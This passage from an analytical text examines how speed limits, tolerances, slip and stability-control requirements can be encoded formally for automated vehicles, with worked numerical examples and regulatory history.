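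Censi and colleagues would learn from local traffic how much clearance to leave around obstacles, so that the car adapts to local driving culture. They would rank the safety rules above the learned clearance as protection. Learning from traffic is reasonable for driving style, but it does not establish what the law means.

Whether driving data can support a legal threshold depends on the wording of the rule. For the duty not to affect other vehicles, braking by the car behind is direct evidence of an effect. The 6-second threshold for driving on the lane line, however, rests only on how long drivers usually take. Some laws also require much better driving than usual. Prakken reports that under Dutch law on collisions between motor vehicles, only a perfect driver can fully escape liability. A threshold that 99.92% of drivers meet could therefore still be too lenient.

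## Speed limits: tolerance, duration and counting

A speed limit includes its threshold, so programmers do not have to derive one from court decisions or traffic recordings. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system that calls balls and strikes, treats the speed limit as a standard example of a rule whose violation appears easy to establish, since a car either exceeded the limit or did not. Yet programmers who encode the same limit for the same drive can disagree on whether the driver should get no tickets or several hundred.

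### Fifty-two programs for one drive

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti showed this in an experiment they reported in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", a chapter of the collection *Robot Law*. They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each worked alone with the same data. The on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius had recorded its speed over an hour-long drive, and the researchers had compiled realistic speed limits by hand.

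Three groups received different instructions. One had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third received a written specification and a spoken briefing on it. A computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed the specification for accuracy.

For this single commute, the letter-of-the-law programs issued an average of 498.3 tickets (standard deviation 453.4), and the intent-of-the-law programs issued an average of 1.5 (standard deviation 5.7). The instruction alone changed the average by a factor of more than 300. Programs written under the same instruction also differed, by hundreds of tickets in the letter-of-the-law group. In the intent-of-the-law group, a standard deviation nearly four times the average suggests that most programs issued no tickets and a few issued many. The specification given to the third group reduced the differences within it but did not eliminate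 them.

Four choices account for much of the spread:

- whether a small excess deserves a ticket at all
- how much sensor error to assume in the driver's favour
- whether a run of consecutive samples above the limit is one violation or many
- whether a minimum time must pass between two tickets

*Strict-ish liability?*, published on Practical Ethics, describes a program at one extreme that issued a ticket for every sensor sample above the speed limit. In the drive that produced the data, the car exceeded the limit on hilly roads even though the driver had set the cruise control exactly to it. A strict program would still have issued tickets, although the driver had done what a careful person would do, and none of the data could settle whether that was right.

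The programmers had no legal training, and a manufacturer would presumably involve a lawyer, so the size of the spread is only a limited guide to certification. But any team would still face the four choices, and the third group still differed after a lawyer had reviewed its specification. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one of the students said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their programs, and the other wanted a secret exemption for herself.

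### One minute of driving under several formulas

A one-minute drive is short enough to follow each choice by hand. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and a recorder samples the car's speed once a second. The trace contains 20 samples at 52 km/h, then one at 57, then 39 at 48.

| Encoding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 50 | violated | 21 samples exceed 50. |
| Never above 52.5 (5% tolerance) | violated | The sample at 57 exceeds 52.5. |
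| Not above 52.5 for more than 2 s | satisfied | Only one sample exceeds 52.5, and the next is back below it. |
| Average over 60 s at most 50 | satisfied | The average is 49.5. |

The average is (20 × 52 + 57 + 39 × 48) / 60 = 2,969 / 60 ≈ 49.5 km/h. It depends heavily on the length of the window. The average is 50.02 km/h over the first 44 seconds and 49.98 km/h over the first 45, so one more second turns a violation into compliance. An average also lets slow driving offset fast driving. A car that spends half a minute at 70 km/h past a school and the other half at 30 km/h in a queue averages exactly 50 km/h.

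The duration rule has a different weakness, because it sets no upper bound on speed. A car could reach 90 km/h and still satisfy the formula if it dropped back to 52.5 within two seconds. It could also alternate between two seconds at 57 and one second at 52 for an entire journey, averaging more than 55 km/h without a violation. An encoder who wants to allow brief overshoots therefore needs a second condition, such as an absolute ceiling, and perhaps a third that limits how often the car may use the allowance.

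Red-light cameras offer a precedent for forgiving short violations. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) notes that they often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes. A car at 50 km/h travels between 1.4 and 2.8 metres in that time. In two seconds it travels 28 metres, long enough to cross a pedestrian crossing and the pavement on either side, so the precedent hardly supports a two-second allowance.

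Under "never above 50", someone must still decide how to count violations. Counting each sample above the limit gives 21 violations in the minute, and counting each episode (an unbroken stretch above the limit) gives one. At ten samples a second, the same driving would give about 210 violations by sample but still one by episode.

Counting each continuous period above the limit as one violation can rank drivers in the wrong order. Suppose two cars drive for an hour in a 50 km/h zone. One holds 70 km/h, while the other wavers between 49.5 and 50.5 km/h and rises above the limit every ten seconds. The first commits one violation and the second commits 360. Requiring a minimum time between counted violations reduces the second number, but the faster car still scores no worse than the other.

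An alternative is to measure both how far a car exceeded the limit and for how long. In the one-minute trace, the car was 2 km/h over for 20 seconds and 7 km/h over for one second. Multiplying each excess by its duration and adding the results gives 47 km/h-seconds, or about 13 metres. This is the extra distance the car travelled in those 21 seconds compared with a car at exactly 50 km/h. On this measure, the hour at 70 km/h gives an excess of 20 kilometres, while the wavering car's excess is less than 250 metres. A certification body that sets a maximum rate of speeding violations has to define the unit first, because a manufacturer could otherwise improve its figures by merging episodes.

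### The limit in force and the speed of the car

All four formulas assume that the limit is 50 km/h throughout and that the recorded speed is correct. On a real road, the limit may depend on the type of vehicle, the time of day, the weather or an electronic sign. It also changes at particular places, and the encoder has to define when the car has passed them.

A car that approaches a town at 70 km/h and starts braking gently, at 2 m/s², when it reaches the 50 km/h sign needs 2.8 seconds and 46 metres to slow down. If the limit applies from the sign, the car is speeding for all of that distance and should have started braking 46 metres earlier. If the encoder allows a 50-metre transition zone, the same approach complies. The second encoding is closer to how many drivers behave, but the sign itself marks no such zone. The encoder must also decide whether the front bumper or the centre of the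 car has to pass the sign, and how to treat position errors. At 70 km/h, an error of 10 metres shifts the start of the limit by 0.5 seconds.

Speed itself can mean the true speed over the ground, the figure on the speedometer or the estimate that the ADS uses for driving. UN Regulation No. 39 governs the relation between the first two. A speedometer must never show less than the true speed, and at the test speeds it may show at most 10% plus 4 km/h more:

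0 ≤ V₁ − V₂ ≤ 0.1 · V₂ + 4 km/h

where V₁ is the displayed speed and V₂ the true speed. Applied at 50 km/h, this permits a display of anything from 50 to 59. Conversely, a car that displays 50 may be travelling at only 42.

If the samples in the trace are displayed speeds, then 52 km/h could correspond to a true speed as low as 43.6 km/h, and the peak of 57 km/h to one as low as 48.2 km/h. The true speed could therefore satisfy "never above 50" even though the displayed speed violates it. If the samples are true speeds, the car did exceed the limit, and the display would have shown at least 52 km/h.

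Wheel sensors add another error because they calculate speed from wheel rotations and an assumed tyre size. If a tyre with a radius of 310 mm loses 6 mm of tread, the wheel turns about 2% faster at the same road speed, and software that still uses the original size reports 51 km/h when the car is doing 50. The paired encodings that the German Aerospace Center team used for the word "generally" also suit this error. With an uncertainty of 1 km/h, a sample counts as lawful up to 49 and as a violation above 51, and anything between is undecided. This doesn't change the results for the example trace, because 48 and 52 both fall outside the undecided range. With an uncertainty of 2.5 km/h, the twenty samples at 52 become undecided and only the peak remains a definite violation.

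### Where tolerances come from

Engineers who want to allow some speed above the limit can copy one of several existing figures, but these serve different purposes. The table applies each figure to a 50 km/h limit and to the example trace, assuming that the trace gives true speeds and that a camera measures them without error.

| Source | Figure | Threshold at a 50 km/h limit | Effect on the trace |
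|---|---|---|---|
| Speedometer rule, UN Regulation No. 39 | The display may exceed the true speed but not fall below it. | 50 | No allowance above the limit |
| German speed cameras | Police deduct 3 km/h up to 100 km/h, and 3% above that. | 53 | The peak counts as 54, and 52 goes unpunished. |
| British police guidance | Enforcement normally starts at 10% plus 2 mph over the limit. | about 58 | No penalty |
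| Usual practice of US police | Officers tolerate 5 to 10 mph. | 58 to 66 | No penalty |
| McLachlan and colleagues | 5% | 52.5 | The peak is a violation. |

Under the regulation, a speedometer can overstate speed but not understate it, so a driver who keeps the display at 50 is driving at 50 or less. Speedometer error, which people sometimes cite as a reason for tolerance, therefore does not justify it. The rule protects drivers from speeding by accident, so an ADS that measures its speed more accurately than a speedometer has less need of an allowance than a human driver.

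The German deduction allows for measurement error. A camera that reads 52 km/h may have recorded a car doing 50, so the police charge drivers only for the speed they can be sure of. British guidance leaves a wider margin and allows officers to act below it. The American figure is Ars Technica's description of what most officers do. In Washington, DC, cameras have led to tickets for driving 11 mph over the limit, and a lawyer has challenged one such ticket because the city's equipment rules were out of date. City officials say the dispute does not concern the cameras' accuracy, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer used technical experience to fight $100 speeding ticket*.

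The 5% tolerance comes from an attempt to encode traffic law in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, where McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) applied their Boolean-logic procedure to British road rules and assessed three production cars against 23 of them on roads around London. They also conclude that because human drivers are not allowed to speed, a self-driving car must be able to keep within the posted limit. The tolerance can be consistent with that conclusion if it covers imperfect measurement and control, but not if a designer sets the car's target speed to 52.5 where the limit is 50.

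### Why an enforcement margin is not permission

When the police ignore a car at 53 km/h, its driver has still broken the limit. The authorities tolerate a margin above the limit because they cannot prove or do not have time to pursue every excess. The limit stays the same, so a court deciding who was at fault in a crash can still consider the excess, and the police can narrow the margin without a change in the law.

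The reasons for the margin also apply poorly to an ADS. A camera operator gives drivers the benefit of the doubt because the operator has only one outside measurement. An ADS continuously records its own speed, so an investigator may have no doubt to resolve in its favour. A manufacturer that plans for 53 km/h in Germany has also used the whole margin before any error occurs. If the car then runs 1 km/h faster than planned on a slope, an accurate camera measures 54 km/h, and the police charge a speed of 51 km/h after subtracting the margin.

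However, Hartzog and colleagues write that legislators created many laws implicitly assuming that enforcement would be lenient. If a legislature chose 50 km/h knowing that police would act only from 58, then a program that punishes drivers at 51 is stricter than the legislature intended. Hartzog made the same point to Ars Technica, distinguishing "law on the books and law on the street". On this view, the intent-of-the-law programmers, with their 1.5 tickets, may have understood the speed limit better than those who followed its wording.

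But excusing a driver for speeding is different from permitting it in advance. An officer who lets a driver go has looked at one case, and the driver could not count on it. If an approval authority accepts "never above 58" as the encoding of a 50 km/h limit, every car of that type may drive at 58 all day, near schools as well as on empty roads. A tolerance need not be a mistake, since *Inside Baseball* describes a sport that deliberately left a gap between a clear rule and its technological enforcement. For traffic law, though, the choice belongs to someone with authority to make rules. Robohub reports that the experiment's results led to a similar warning against letting third parties code laws.

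An encoder can allow for control errors without raising the limit by writing separate rules for the planned speed and the measured speed. Manas and colleagues describe planning software that treats the legal limit as a hard constraint, which no planned trajectory may break, and treats rules that may sometimes be broken as penalties to weigh against other goals. A test could require the planned speed never to exceed 50 km/h, but allow the measured speed to exceed 50 by, say, 1 km/h for two seconds. The hilly commute would then cause few violations, but a car that planned to drive at 52 would fail even if it held that speed precisely.

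### Too fast below the limit

A car can also drive too fast while staying below the number on the sign. German traffic regulations require drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the traffic, visibility and the weather, and to go no faster than allows them to stop within the distance they can see. The posted limit applies even in the best conditions. It is a ceiling on top of this duty, so a complete encoding has the form

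always, v(t) ≤ min(posted limit, highest speed suited to the conditions)

The second quantity has no fixed value. For visibility, an encoder can derive it from the stopping distance:

v · t_r + v² / (2b) ≤ d

where t_r is the reaction time, b the deceleration under braking and d the distance the car can see. Suppose the last 39 seconds of the example trace take place in fog on wet cobblestones, with 30 metres of visibility and a deceleration of 4 m/s². With a reaction time of one second, the highest permissible speed is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. At 48 km/h, the car would need 35.6 metres to stop. The 39 samples that satisfied all four encodings of the speed limit are now violations.

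If the encoder instead assumes that an ADS reacts in half a second, the cap rises to 49 km/h and the same samples comply. The deceleration matters as much, and it depends on the road's grip, from which an encoder can also derive a separate speed cap. Whether a car driving at 48 km/h under a limit of 50 complies can therefore depend on the values assumed for reaction time and grip.

McLachlan and colleagues explain why this half of the rule is harder to encode. Technical regulations for manufacturers, like the one on speedometers, give precise instructions, while laws for drivers rely on open terms such as reasonable care. They call this difference the semantic normative gap. If a manufacturer encodes only the posted limit, which is the part of speed law most like a technical regulation, its monitor will report perfect compliance even when the car drives at 50 through fog.

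### Strict compliance or the speed of traffic

In 2015 the supplier Delphi sent a prototype automated Audi from San Francisco to New York. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* reports that the car kept to every speed limit, even where this impeded traffic, and that other drivers responded with rude gestures. The article argues that automated cars should sometimes exceed the limit. There is still disagreement over whether an ADS should follow the sign or the surrounding traffic. US recalls have also dealt with speed and stopping behaviour.

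One argument for matching the speed of traffic is that slower cars risk being hit from behind. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren says a driver who obeyed the 55 mph limit on a motorway in suburban Maryland would run that risk. This is one commuter's opinion, but older data lend it some support. David Solomon's 1964 study of US rural highways found that drivers near the average speed had lower crash rates than slower or faster drivers. People often cite this finding to argue that differences in speed cause crashes, whatever the limit. But later researchers found that much of the risk for slow vehicles came from cars that had slowed down to turn, and those crashes are little evidence of the danger of driving steadily at 55 mph.

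In 1997 Craig Kloeden and colleagues compared cars involved in injury crashes in 60 km/h zones in Adelaide, Australia, with other cars at the same places. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above 60, and they found no clear increase for slower cars. At the edge of the British enforcement margin, about 69 km/h in such a zone, the risk would be more than three times as high as at the limit. These figures describe human drivers, and an ADS that reacts faster may have a lower risk at every speed.

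Faster reactions do not shorten the braking distance, however. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes and stops just short of a child. A car at 52.5 km/h, within a 5% tolerance, that starts braking equally hard at the same point would hit the child at 16 km/h, and one at 57 km/h would hit the child at 27 km/h.

Enforcement data also suggest that slowing traffic makes roads safer. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites research by Sadeghi and colleagues, which found that enforcement, road design and speed-limiting devices can significantly reduce speeds, crashes and injuries. New York City's transport department reported in 2025 that places with speed cameras had 14% fewer injuries and deaths than places without them. Such comparisons are imperfect because cities do not choose camera sites at random. They also measure what happens when most drivers slow down, which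 may differ from the effect of a few law-abiding cars among many fast ones. *Need for speed?* argues that the law should require nearly all vehicles to have a device that prevents them from exceeding the limit. If all cars had one, the conflict between the limit and the flow of traffic would largely disappear.

The law also treats obeying the limit and impeding traffic as separate questions. German regulations forbid obstructing others by driving slowly without good reason, but they do not oblige anyone to speed. The Google car that Californian police stopped for driving too slowly is a weak example for the argument that cars should exceed the limit to keep up with traffic, since it was driving well below the limit. According to Robohub's *No, a Google car was not ticketed for going too slow*, it belonged to a class of light electric vehicles that must not be capable of more than 25 mph,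 and there was nothing to ticket.

An encoding that follows traffic would need several new definitions, including which cars count as traffic. Suppose the limit is 55 mph and the five nearest cars, from closest to farthest, are travelling at 56, 60, 66, 68 and 70 mph. The median speed is 66 mph for all five cars but 60 mph for the nearest three. An ADS doing 63 mph would then comply with the five-car version and violate the three-car version, although both are meant to encode keeping up with traffic. As automated cars become more common, they would increasingly take their speed from each other, with no fixed limit to stop speeds from gradually rising.

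The safety evidence favours the strict encoding on streets with pedestrians, where small differences in speed matter most and a following driver can easily slow down. The evidence is less decisive on a motorway where nearly everyone exceeds the limit, because the danger to a single slower car is plausible but poorly measured. An ADS can reduce that danger by keeping to the right-hand lane. If the road authority considers the prevailing speed safe, it can raise the posted limit, which would apply to human drivers too and change only the number in the formula.

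## Slippage: preventing, limiting or recovering from it

Suppose a manufacturer's requirement reads "the vehicle shall mitigate slippage". "Mitigate" can mean preventing slippage, limiting it or recovering from it, and "slippage" can refer to a single wheel or to the whole car. An engineer who encodes this requirement must also allow some slip, because a tyre needs it to work.

### Slip and friction

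The surface of a freely rolling wheel moves as fast as the car. Under braking the wheel turns more slowly, and the slip ratio measures the difference:

λ = (v − ωr) / v

where v is the speed of the car, ω the rotational speed of the wheel and r its radius, so that ωr is the speed of the wheel's surface. If the car travels at 20 m/s and the wheel's surface moves at 18 m/s, the slip ratio is 0.1. A freely rolling wheel has a slip ratio of 0 and a locked wheel has a slip ratio of 1. When the car accelerates, the wheel's surface moves faster than the car, and engineers usually divide by the wheel-surface speed instead.

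A rule against all tyre slip would forbid both braking and steering. A wheel brakes only when it turns more slowly than the car moves, because this slip stretches the rubber touching the road, and the stretching produces the braking force. In a bend, the tyre points at a small angle to its direction of travel, called the slip angle, and the sideways distortion of the rubber pushes the car around the bend.

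The friction coefficient μ is the largest horizontal force a tyre can transmit, divided by the load on it. On a level road it limits the car's deceleration to μg, which is about 7.8 m/s² on dry asphalt with μ = 0.8 and 2.9 m/s² on a slippery road with μ = 0.3. As slip increases from zero, the braking force rises steeply to a peak, typically at a slip ratio between 0.1 and 0.3 on paved roads, then usually falls until the wheel locks.

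The braking force lost when a wheel locks depends on the surface. UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers car brakes, describes slippery test surfaces by the ratio of peak friction to locked-wheel friction, and normally allows ratios from 1.0 to 2.0. A locked wheel loses no braking force at a ratio of 1.0 and brakes half as hard as the tyre could at 2.0.

A locked front wheel cannot steer on any surface, because friction acts against the direction of sliding wherever the wheel points. Short of locking, braking and steering share the available grip, approximately according to

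a_brake² + a_side² ≤ (μg)²

With μ = 0.8, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² has about 5.1 m/s² left for steering.

### Five readings of one sentence

No published work appears to compare different encodings of a slippage requirement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) comes closest in method. It describes a system that exposes ambiguity by producing several non-equivalent, machine-checkable encodings of one requirement, but it covers medical-device software. The five readings in the table and the braking example after them are therefore hypothetical. For each encoding, the last column describes a drive that satisfies it even though something has gone wrong.

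| Reading | Encoding | A bad drive that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | Always, slip is at most 0.2. | The car brakes too gently to stop in time. |
| Duration | Slip is never above 0.2 for more than 0.3 s. | A wheel locks for 0.25 s, grips for an instant and locks again. |
| Recovery | Whenever slip exceeds 0.2, it returns to 0.1 or less within 0.5 s. | Both front wheels lock for 0.4 s, and at 20 m/s the car travels 8 m without steering. |
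| Speed cap | Always, speed is at most √(μgR) in a bend of radius R. | The car slides on ice that its software took for a wet road. |
| Course | Always, the car stays in its lane and points roughly along it. | All four wheels lock, and the car slides straight into an obstacle. |

Only the first three encodings refer to slip. The speed cap applies before any wheel slips, and the course encoding concerns the car's path, whether or not its wheels slip. A drive can easily satisfy one encoding and violate another.

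The recovery reading resembles a published formula by Zhao and colleagues for returning to the right-hand lane. The formula requires that, at every moment of a 25-second period, the car is back in that lane at some point in the next five seconds. However, they explain it in words as requiring that the car always be able to return within five seconds. A car that spends six seconds overtaking, with a free gap beside it throughout, satisfies the explanation but violates the formula. The same mismatch could arise in an encoding of slippage if being able to regain grip were confused with actually regaining it.

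*A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems* (Ahmad, 2021) introduces a logic for formal verification, with a simplified traction-control program as the running example. The requirement is that wheel rotation falls below a threshold at some moment between one and five seconds after the car loses traction. This condition suits wheels that spin because of too much power, but a locked wheel also satisfies it, because it does not rotate at all, even though its slip ratio is 1. To cover braking as well, the formula would have to use slip instead of wheel rotation.

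### A short peak in slip

A car brakes hard from 20 m/s. The slip ratio jumps to 0.30, stays there for 0.15 seconds and then settles at 0.12 for the rest of the stop.

| Encoding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0.2 | violated | The peak is 0.30. |
| Not above 0.2 for more than 0.3 s | satisfied | The peak lasts 0.15 s. |
| Back to 0.1 within 0.5 s | violated | Slip settles at 0.12. |

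The last verdict is questionable because on many surfaces a tyre brakes hardest at a slip ratio close to 0.12, so the car violates this encoding by braking well. Easing the brakes until slip fell to 0.1 could lengthen the stop. The same drive would pass if the target were 0.15 instead of 0.1. Someone who knows the tyre's friction curve therefore needs to choose the target, as a lawyer reviewing the formula would be unlikely to notice the problem.

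An encoder must also decide whether recovery has to last. Anti-lock systems release and reapply the brakes several times a second, which makes slip oscillate by design. A drive in which slip swings between 0.08 and 0.25 every 0.2 seconds satisfies both the duration and the recovery encodings, but it fails if the encoder also requires slip to stay below 0.1 for a full second after recovering.

The requirement "the vehicle shall mitigate slippage" does not specify how to combine slip values from a car's four wheels. Suppose a formula forbids slip above 0.2 for more than 0.3 seconds. During braking, slip exceeds 0.2 at the left front wheel for the first 0.2 seconds, then at the right front wheel for the next 0.2 seconds. This satisfies the formula if each wheel is checked separately, but violates it if the formula uses the highest slip of any wheel, which stays above 0.2 for 0.4 seconds.

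The slip ratio also depends on the car's true speed, which wheel sensors cannot supply while all the wheels are slipping. At 20 m/s, a slip ratio of 0.30 means that the wheel's surface moves at 14 m/s. If the software underestimates the car's speed as 17 m/s, it calculates (17 − 14) / 17 ≈ 0.18, and the drive passes even the strict bound. An error of 0.2 m/s in the wheel-surface speed changes the slip ratio by 0.01 at a car speed of 20 m/s but by 0.2 at 1 m/s, so the formal rule needs a minimum speed below which it does not apply.

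### A speed cap for a bend

A car in a bend of radius R needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, and on a level road friction supplies at most μg. The highest speed at which the tyres can hold the car on its path is therefore

v = √(μgR)

For a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the cap is 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) if μ is 0.3 and 14.0 m/s (50 km/h) if μ is 0.4. A car at 13 m/s violates the cap if μ is 0.3 but complies if μ is 0.4, and the verdict changes at about 0.345. A posted limit of 50 km/h does not affect the verdict.

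Until its tyres are near their limit, an ADS can seldom measure friction directly and has to infer it from temperature, rain and the appearance of the road. Suppose the ADS estimates 0.4, but invisible ice has reduced the true value to 0.3. The car complies if the assessor uses the estimate, even as it slides out of the bend, but violates the rule if the assessor uses the true value, although its software may have had no way to detect the ice. Judging a decision by the information available at the time seems fairer, but manufacturers could then comply more easily by estimating friction optimistically.

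A pair of encodings like those the German Aerospace Center team used for "generally" would show the uncertainty. If the ADS can only estimate that friction is between 0.3 and 0.4, the drive complies up to 12.1 m/s and violates the rule above 14.0 m/s. Between those speeds, the verdict is undecided. The manufacturer could reduce the number of undecided drives by improving the ADS's friction estimates or making it drive more slowly.

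At the capped speed, the bend takes all of the tyres' grip and leaves none for braking. If the car must also be able to brake at 2 m/s² for an obstacle, the formula for shared grip lowers the cap at μ = 0.3 from 12.1 to 10.4 m/s. A requirement to mitigate slippage doesn't specify how much grip to reserve for braking, so whoever writes the encoding has to decide.

### Anti-lock braking: brief locking is allowed

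Regulators have had to settle similar wording for cars with human drivers. UN Regulation No. 13-H defines an anti-lock system as one that automatically controls the degree of slip of one or more wheels during braking. Under this definition, the system controls slip rather than eliminating it.

In the main test, a wheel whose own sensor controls its brake must not lock when the tester suddenly brakes with full force. Testers repeat this from 40 km/h and from a higher speed of up to 120 km/h, on a surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.8 and on one with 0.3 or less. Taken alone, this requires the slip ratio to stay strictly below 1. But a later paragraph allows "brief periods of wheel-locking" in the same tests, and any wheel may lock once the car is below 15 km/h. The low-speed exemption also excludes the speeds at which the slip ratio is hardest to measure.

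Wheels controlled only through the sensors of other wheels may lock at any speed, as long as the car remains stable and steerable. For these wheels, the regulation uses the course reading and sets numerical limits. The car must not exceed a yaw angle of 15° or leave a lane 3.5 metres wide. A car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle of the lane can therefore drift 0.85 metres to either side, or less if it also turns.

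The regulation does not define how long a "brief" wheel lock can last. The technical service that conducts the approval test on a track can judge whether the locking was brief, but a programmer who simulates the test has to choose a limit. A wheel that locks for 0.2 seconds would pass with a limit of 0.3 seconds and fail with a limit of 0.1. The regulation leaves a similar choice open when a braking car passes from a slippery surface to one with good grip, where deceleration must rise to the appropriate value "within a reasonable time".

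A braking system could avoid locking by braking weakly, which is the weakness of the bound reading. The regulation closes this gap by also requiring the car to use most of the available friction:

ε = z_AL / k ≥ 0.75

where z_AL is the greatest deceleration the car achieves with the anti-lock system working, as a fraction of g, and k is the friction coefficient measured without locking the wheels. On a surface with k = 0.3, the car must decelerate at 0.225 g, or 2.2 m/s². From 50 km/h, it then needs 43.7 metres to stop, compared with 32.8 metres if it used all the friction. An encoding of "mitigate slippage" for an ADS probably needs a similar minimum, since otherwise the easiest way to comply is to brake too little.

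### Stability control: yaw rate at set times

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to keep a car from spinning or from going straight in a bend. The United States required it on light vehicles through Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 126. NHTSA estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) that the technology would reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and 59% for SUVs.

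The standard prescribes one manoeuvre instead of defining loss of control in general. In this manoeuvre, called "sine with dwell", a machine turns the steering wheel one way, then the other, holds it there briefly and returns it to straight ahead. Instruments record the car's sideways movement and its yaw rate, which is how fast it rotates about its vertical axis.

| When | Requirement |
|---|---|
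| 1.07 s after steering begins | The car has moved sideways by at least 1.83 m, or 1.52 m if its permitted gross weight exceeds 3,500 kg. |
| 1 s after steering ends | The yaw rate is at most 35% of its peak. |
| 1.75 s after steering ends | The yaw rate is at most 20% of its peak. |

The standard published by NHTSA (2014) specifies that the relevant peak is the first one after the steering wheel passes through the straight-ahead position. The 20% limit also appears in a summary by CarSim, a supplier of simulation software that reproduces the test. UN Regulation No. 140, which covers stability control for type approval, uses the same manoeuvre and limits.

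The two yaw-rate limits are a form of the recovery reading. If the yaw rate peaks at 40° per second, it must have fallen to no more than 14° per second after one second and 8° after 1.75 seconds. A car whose yaw rate is 13° per second and then 9° fails, as does one that goes from 15° to 0°, although the second car ends up more stable. The standard sets no limit between the two instants, so a car could in theory start rotating faster again and still pass. This matters little on a test track, because the rotation of a real car normally dies away steadily. The same two-point check would be much less reliable if an engineer applied it to every swerve of an ADS in traffic, where steering continues and the road changes.

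A car can also keep its yaw rate low by hardly responding to the steering wheel, which would be dangerous when the driver is trying to avoid an obstacle. The minimum sideways displacement requirement rules this out. NHTSA was concerned about aggressive rollover-prevention systems, and its research had found one that left a mid-sized SUV less able to move sideways than a 15-passenger van or a stretched limousine.

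Manufacturers' associations disputed the displacement threshold and proposed lowering it to 5.5 feet (1.68 metres) for vehicles above 5,500 pounds (about 2,500 kg). The agency answered that this would give minivans and mid-sized SUVs the same concession as large vans and trucks. It set the lower threshold at 5 feet (1.52 metres), but only for vehicles above 3,500 kg. With the same steering input, a 3,000 kg SUV that moved sideways by 1.70 metres would have passed under the associations' proposal but fails under the final rule.

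The final rule also changed how much steering the displacement test requires. The agency had proposed at least 180° at the steering wheel, but the same angle turns the front wheels less in a typical pickup than in a typical car. The rule now scales the angle to each vehicle, averaging 147° for passenger cars and 230° for pickups. It uses the angle the steering machine is set to produce, whether or not the vehicle reaches it. Some power steering systems cannot keep up with the machine, and if the rule used the measured angle, a car that never reached the required angle could not fail, however poorly it responded.

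### Why there is no test for understeer

FMVSS 126 requires a stability control system to limit both oversteer, in which the car's rear slides outwards and it begins to spin, and understeer, in which the front wheels slide and the car turns less than the driver intends. But the standard's test covers only oversteer and responsiveness.

Several organisations objected to this when the agency proposed the standard. The supplier BorgWarner wanted the agency either to add a test or to remove the requirement until one existed. Advocates, a safety group, argued that without performance criteria the requirement was unenforceable. NHTSA replied that it knew of no suitable test and gave several reasons:

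- Published understeer tests measure the mild understeer of everyday driving, in which stability control never intervenes.
- Manufacturers often program SUVs not to correct understeer on dry roads, because the correction could tip the vehicle over. Any test would therefore have to take place on a slippery surface.
- The friction of wet asphalt varies with wind, sunlight, temperature and wear. Basalt tiles are very expensive and nearly as slippery as ice, and no site in the country had a large enough area of them.
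- When there is too little grip for a manoeuvre, the best that any system can achieve is a controlled drift, which is hard to distinguish from understeer.

The agency expected an understeer test to take several more years to develop. It was unwilling to wait because it expected stability control to save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It therefore kept understeer in the definition of a stability control system and required hardware that can brake each wheel separately. Manufacturers must also provide, on request, engineering documents showing how their software limits understeer.

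The proposed definition required systems to limit understeer "when appropriate". The agency deleted these two words to make the requirement more objective. Read literally, the final text requires a system to always limit understeer, although the agency accepted that many SUVs would not do so on dry roads. Manufacturers now have to explain in their documents when intervention is appropriate, much as they would in a safety case. This allows for legitimate differences between vehicles, but two manufacturers can interpret the same requirement differently, and no common test will show which vehicle performs better.

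The gap remains in Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025), the revision of the Canadian standard that took effect in August 2025. The title of its sine-with-dwell test still mentions oversteer intervention and responsiveness but not understeer.

Simulation would remove one of the agency's difficulties, because the engineer could set the road's exact friction for every run. The tester would instead have to show that the simulated tyres behave like real ones on a wet or icy surface. Simulation would also make it easier to tell a controlled drift from understeer, since a simulator can record every slip angle without optical instruments, but someone would still have to set the threshold between the two.

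### Road grip in recent driving systems

An ADS chooses its own speed, so its developers can use the speed-cap reading more directly than the designers of anti-lock brakes could. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that receives a camera image and data about the car and produces throttle and steering commands. They also encoded parts of the UK Highway Code, including Rule 125, which advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. Their encoding compares the car's speed with

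DS = min(SL_layout, SL_users, SL_weather, SL_visibility)

where each SL is a speed threshold for one aspect of the situation: the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility. A separate vision-language model labels the conditions from the image. The program then predicts the car's speed a short time after each proposed command and reports a violation if that speed exceeds DS.

When trained only on demonstrations, the driving model complied with the speed rule in 43.6% of the icy-road samples and in 100% of the samples for clear weather, wet roads and bends. The researchers continued the training with a reward for satisfying the encoded rules, and compliance on icy roads rose to 100%. They attribute the low first figure to the demonstrations, which did not always comply with the rules.

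The 43.6% figure measures how often the model stayed below a speed threshold, not how often the car would have kept its grip, because the encoding contains neither slip nor a friction coefficient, and the program that predicts the car's motion leaves out tyre slip. The same encoding supplied the reward during training and the pass criterion in the evaluation, so the rise to 100% shows that the model learned to satisfy the encoding. If the threshold for ice were too high for a particular bend, the model could still score 100% while the car slid off the road.

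Dagda and colleagues describe simulator driving data from clear and rainy weather, so some of the images labelled icy may have shown wet roads. All the results come from recorded simulator data, so the model was never tested on the consequences of its own driving.

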